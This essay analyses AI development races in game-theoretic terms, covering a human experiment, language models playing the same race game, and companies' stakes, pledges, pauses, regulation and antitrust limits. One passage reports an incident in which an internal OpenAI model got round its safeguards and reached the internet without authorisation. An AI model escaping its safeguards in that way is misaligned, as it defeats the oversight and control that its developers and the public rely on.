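In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see and respond to a rival. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Both players then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

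A player earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest received another 100 points, or both received 50 if they tied. But the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was p (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Each point was worth two pence.

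In a single round, Unsafe is dominant, and both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, so there is no dilemma. The possible setback changes this over the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose Safe tie without risk and expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p). Mutual safety is therefore better for both when 59 > 68(1 − p), or when p is above 9/68 (about 13 per cent).

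If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the Unsafe player wins the race and has an expected payoff of (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p), while the Safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If players have to choose one action for the whole race, these payoffs produce four different games as p rises.

| Maximum chance of a setback (p) | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Unsafe is dominant and better for both |
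| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | assurance game |
| Above 92% | Safe is dominant |

On this simplified view, none of the three groups played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players with p = 60 per cent should choose Safe if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the other player will, while players with p = 90 per cent need to be only 3 per cent sure. Safe play should therefore be much more common at 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference in this direction before collecting data, but found none.

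| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

One possible reason is that players could change their choice from round to round. Someone who chooses Unsafe once against a player who always chooses Safe wins by half a step, with little risk. Even at p = 90 per cent, doing so earns about 97 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium when players can switch, although a player who copies the other's last move can discourage this tactic. The group with p = 10 per cent did choose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

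The researchers' second prediction also failed. Before the race, participants chose between gambles, and those who preferred riskier ones were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. The clearest pattern, found in unplanned analyses, was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a regression that also accounted for participants' own last choice and their position, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4.

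The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the article's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the regression left out the players' first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe.

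People who dislike being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, might take more risks to catch up. But a 100-point prize gives a selfish player the same reason, so the experiment doesn't separate the two motives. It also differs from the models above because a setback harms only the player who suffers it. A player who falls behind is safe from setbacks, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the follower loses its profits along with the leader. The experiment shows that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it doesn't test whether a shared disaster would hold them back.

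### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
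| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

(The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models.) GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but it had little predictive value for GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

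The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level of risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose it when the risk was 10 per cent, but only 54 per cent of the time when the risk was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it came closer than people did to making the best choice given the payoffs.

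Pham and colleagues tested how falling behind affected two of the models in races between three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as someone who liked risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, at 63 per cent against 50 per cent. Players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead, so leading may not have caused the model to choose Unsafe more often. When the prompt did not describe the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 per cent of the time in every position. That description had a far larger effect than position did. In the five main models tested with it, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage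 points.

It isn't clear how well any of these models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 per cent about expected payoffs. Replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q could also change its choices, depending on which letter stood for which action. The results may be some evidence of how a company's AI agents would behave if it let them make such decisions, but poor evidence of how its directors would behave.

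## What developers' stakes and promises say about their payoffs

What the companies' real directors do is better evidence, but it is hard to interpret because the same act can be the best choice in several games. A company in either a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game would welcome a law that made everyone pace, since in both games it prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing. Companies in the two games act differently only when nobody enforces pacing.

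| Conduct | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game | Pacing is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a rule that binds everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| Paces without enforcement if it expects rivals to pace | no | yes | yes |
| Paces while rivals race | no | no | yes |

A company that slows down to take precautions while its rivals race may fear a disaster or value its rivals' success. It may also be acting out of ordinary self-interest, because some precautions pay for themselves by protecting trade secrets or attracting customers. Or it might slow down briefly to see whether its rivals will follow.

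### Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Shareholdings are easier to measure than motives. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its amended prospectus gave Amazon 14.7 per cent of the company after the offering and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both also develop their own AI models. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes, which are loans that can become shares. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably diluted it.

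A stake that a firm itself holds in another developer counts as a weight of the same size on that developer's payoff. Google and Amazon are therefore below both thresholds of the standard example (1/4 and 2/3), so defection would still be dominant for them, even if Amazon converted its notes. Microsoft would be just above the lower threshold.

In the worked example of two developers racing, pacing becomes dominant at a weight a of about 0.68 if a disaster is worth 0. Smaller stakes can be enough to make pacing dominant if a disaster is worse than that. If it is worth −D, pacing is dominant when D is at least about 2.1 − 3.1a.

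| Stake | Weight a | D at which pacing becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1 |
| Google in Anthropic | 0.137 | 1.7 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 0.147 | 1.7 |
| Amazon in Anthropic, all notes converted | 0.238 | 1.4 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI (October 2025) | 0.27 | 1.3 |

A stake of this size could therefore lead a company to pace if it is already almost worried enough about a disaster to do so, but it couldn't end a race between companies that aren't that worried.

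These weights apply only to the owners' decisions. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders keep control through a separate class of shares. This arrangement gives Anthropic no reason to care about Google's profits. If Google slowed down, companies it doesn't own would also benefit. If its customers left for Anthropic and OpenAI in equal numbers, Google would recover about 7 cents of each dollar those rivals gained, assuming it owns none of OpenAI.

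Anthropic and OpenAI have no known stake in each other. Anthropic's prospectus discloses only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, joined a private sale of shares alongside the offering, but the filing doesn't name holders below 5 per cent.

Amazon, Google and Nvidia also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers, and this interest may conflict with their interest as shareholders. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. By early 2026 Anthropic had also made long-term commitments of more than $417 billion for computing capacity. A shareholder gains if Anthropic does well,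 whether by racing or by pacing, but a supplier of computing power gains most if Anthropic keeps needing more of it, which is more likely in a race.

### Sharing the prize or joining the leader

Companies that own nothing in each other could still agree to share what they win. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield named five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety. In the terms used here, four of them change the payoffs:

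- shared upside, which raises R
- low exposure to rivals who don't cooperate, which raises S
- low advantage from exploiting those who do, which lowers T
- shared downside, which lowers P.

The remaining condition is trust, which raises q, the probability a developer assigns to its rival cooperating. Of the three games in the table above, trust matters only in the assurance game.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would share the upside by committing in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. A reward transfer goes to the rival, but this money goes to the public, so its effect depends on whether the developer cares about the recipients. If both developers in the worked example promise to donate a share w of the prize, and each values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, then a safe win by the rival is worth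 w to the other developer. Enmity therefore falls to 1 − w, and pacing becomes dominant once they donate about 68 per cent.

The clause also affects developers who don't care about the recipients, because it makes winning less valuable without making a disaster less harmful. If such a developer donates half the prize, the D at which pacing becomes dominant falls from 2.1 to about 1.1.

OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, promising that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Only a company with very low enmity towards such a rival would want to keep this promise, because it would be giving up its own chance of winning. But OpenAI itself judges whether a project is aligned with its values and whether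 it is close enough to AGI. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, which could mean that the promise was empty or that OpenAI thought neither condition had been met.

### Promises that depend on a lead or on everyone

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, to make pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead. In an assurance game, a player's decision to pause would depend instead on what it expected its rivals to do.

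Anthropic's policy is closer to how the leading state behaves in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader may pause even while the laggard races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the race has no finish line, the leader becomes less willing to wait as its lead grows. The policy therefore makes most sense for a company that fears a disaster and thinks the race has a finish line.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American noted that the company had confidentially filed for its public offering days earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". The objection is fair, because a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma that expected at least one rival to refuse would make the same offer as a company in an assurance game with many rivals.

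### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators embedded in each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unconditionally to the evaluators only. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that this commitment is credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, whereas the other two steps would also bind its competitors.

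OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. One company moved first and its main rival matched it without enforcement, as players in an assurance game would.

But evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, and both companies gain public trust by letting them in. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. The pledges are therefore about as consistent with self-interest as with an assurance game. They could still make pacing easier to sustain if they helped each company notice sooner that its rival had sped up.

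Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", presumably because each would keep its position relative to the others. According to ABC News, he also argued that countries would lose little strategic advantage by slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If racing alone gains a country so little, its payoff from doing so (T) may be no higher than its payoff when both countries pace (R), and two countries that fear a disaster would be in an assurance game. But Amodei also called regulation the most effective method because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily, so he evidently expects some companies to race even if the rest pace.

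OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September, when it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Business Standard reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. OpenAI said the pause set it back against competitors.

OpenAI had a private reason to pause after the incident, even though the pause looks like pacing while rivals race. A model that breaks out of OpenAI's systems can damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, whatever its rivals do. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI takes such incidents seriously, but it only weakly indicates how the company values a shared disaster.

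### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's measures as first steps towards a framework that he wants Congress to make law. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

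Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence so far that some pacing is a dominant strategy for a leading developer, because Anthropic acted without a promise from its rivals. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly critical account of the essay, reports that Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

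How much Anthropic gave up is less certain. The company wanted the time partly to protect its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Preventing theft protects its commercial lead, so a selfish company might have waited for that reason alone. Better alignment also protects other people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of it.

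The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks each year, the improvement would be about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier.

Tech Trenches adds that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training begins. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as one of the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that new products kept arriving on time, including two models ten days before the listing.

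Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence of how much investors expected the delay to cost, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

The waiting periods in the same announcement are more informative. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, only as a law that would bind every leading developer. Anthropic behaves like a company whose dominant strategy is to wait briefly, but which would wait longer only if it trusted its rivals to do the same or a law made them.

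Since Amodei asks for a law, he seems to think the larger amount is a Prisoner's Dilemma for at least some of his rivals, though he could be wrong about them. But companies in an assurance game might also ask for a law, because it would remove their doubts about each other.

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. thezvi asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he wouldn't, he prefers mutual development to a mutual pause, and by his preferences the lack of a pause isn't a failure of cooperation.

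Amodei's account of how safety practices spread also makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge. He describes a "race to the top" in which people often join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and other companies become interested in that practice when candidates tell them this. If safe practices attract enough good staff, a company that cares only about profit will adopt them without any agreement. But he admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

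### OpenAI's answer and the White House accord

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. They also wanted common standards, so that a careful company wouldn't lose out to a careless one.

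That concern exists in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and an assurance game. UA.News notes that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Standards without penalties could work in an assurance game, but only if companies could clearly see who was complying. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it in different ways.

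The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. CNA reported that officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for it.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

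None of these milestones limits how fast a company may advance its models. The controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways, and a company that had recently had such an incident would have good reason to adopt them even without the accord. Self-interest alone therefore best explains the accord. It could build trust if rivals learned what the auditors found, but the published milestones don't require the companies to share those findings.

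### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an established firm shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

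In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is winning.

A lead can make pacing attractive without any unusual fear of disaster. In the worked example, a developer who races alone causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, so even certain victory would be worth only 0.85 to it. If the leader would win at least 85 per cent of the time when both paced, it would gain nothing by breaking an agreement, even with e = 1 and D = 0. The laggard would win at most 15 per cent of the time under that agreement, so it would have much less reason to sign.

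The evidence is mixed on whether capture is the whole explanation. If it were, we would expect leaders to support pacing and laggards to oppose it. But Elon Musk, whose AI company wasn't leading, endorsed Amodei's September essay, though he gave up nothing by doing so. Amodei's proposals would let regulators block Anthropic's own models, keep companies liable for the harm they cause, and allow states to pass stricter laws. A firm that wanted only protection from competitors wouldn't need these provisions, although it might accept them in exchange for a law that hurt smaller rivals more.

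Critics found more support for their view in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok responds to the charge of capture by arguing that firms usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is public and most people distrust the industry. None of this settles Anthropic's motives, because a company can both fear a disaster and profit from the rules that would prevent it, and either motive would lead to much the same conduct.

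### The limits of antitrust law

Even companies that want to slow down together may not be free to agree to it. Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let developers discuss limits on the pace of development.

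Congress was considering a narrower provision in a defence bill that would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but wouldn't cover agreements on speed (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks without an exemption.

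These limits matter most if the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because then they need a binding agreement or a law. In an assurance game, each company might announce its plans and wait to see what the others do. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this with the evaluators. But this is harder when rivals can't tell whether a company has slowed down unless it reveals its training schedule.

### Rivals outside any agreement

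Some of the most important players have refused to take part in a slowdown. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance.

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that this plan assumes Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. According to the column, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear disaster more, not when it has fewer chips.

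The column is right about the model, but a larger lead also makes the laggard's refusal to pause less dangerous. If chip controls doubled the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard would pause only if it feared disaster slightly more, with C at 4.1 instead of 3.6. But if it raced while the leader paused, its chance of winning would fall from 38 to 8 per cent, and the risk of disaster would fall from nearly 6 to about 1 per cent. The leader could then slow down at an acceptable risk without the laggard's agreement, provided that the controls worked and didn't provoke an attack.

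An agreement with China would also have to be verifiable. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. According to the column, however, satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. The column cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.
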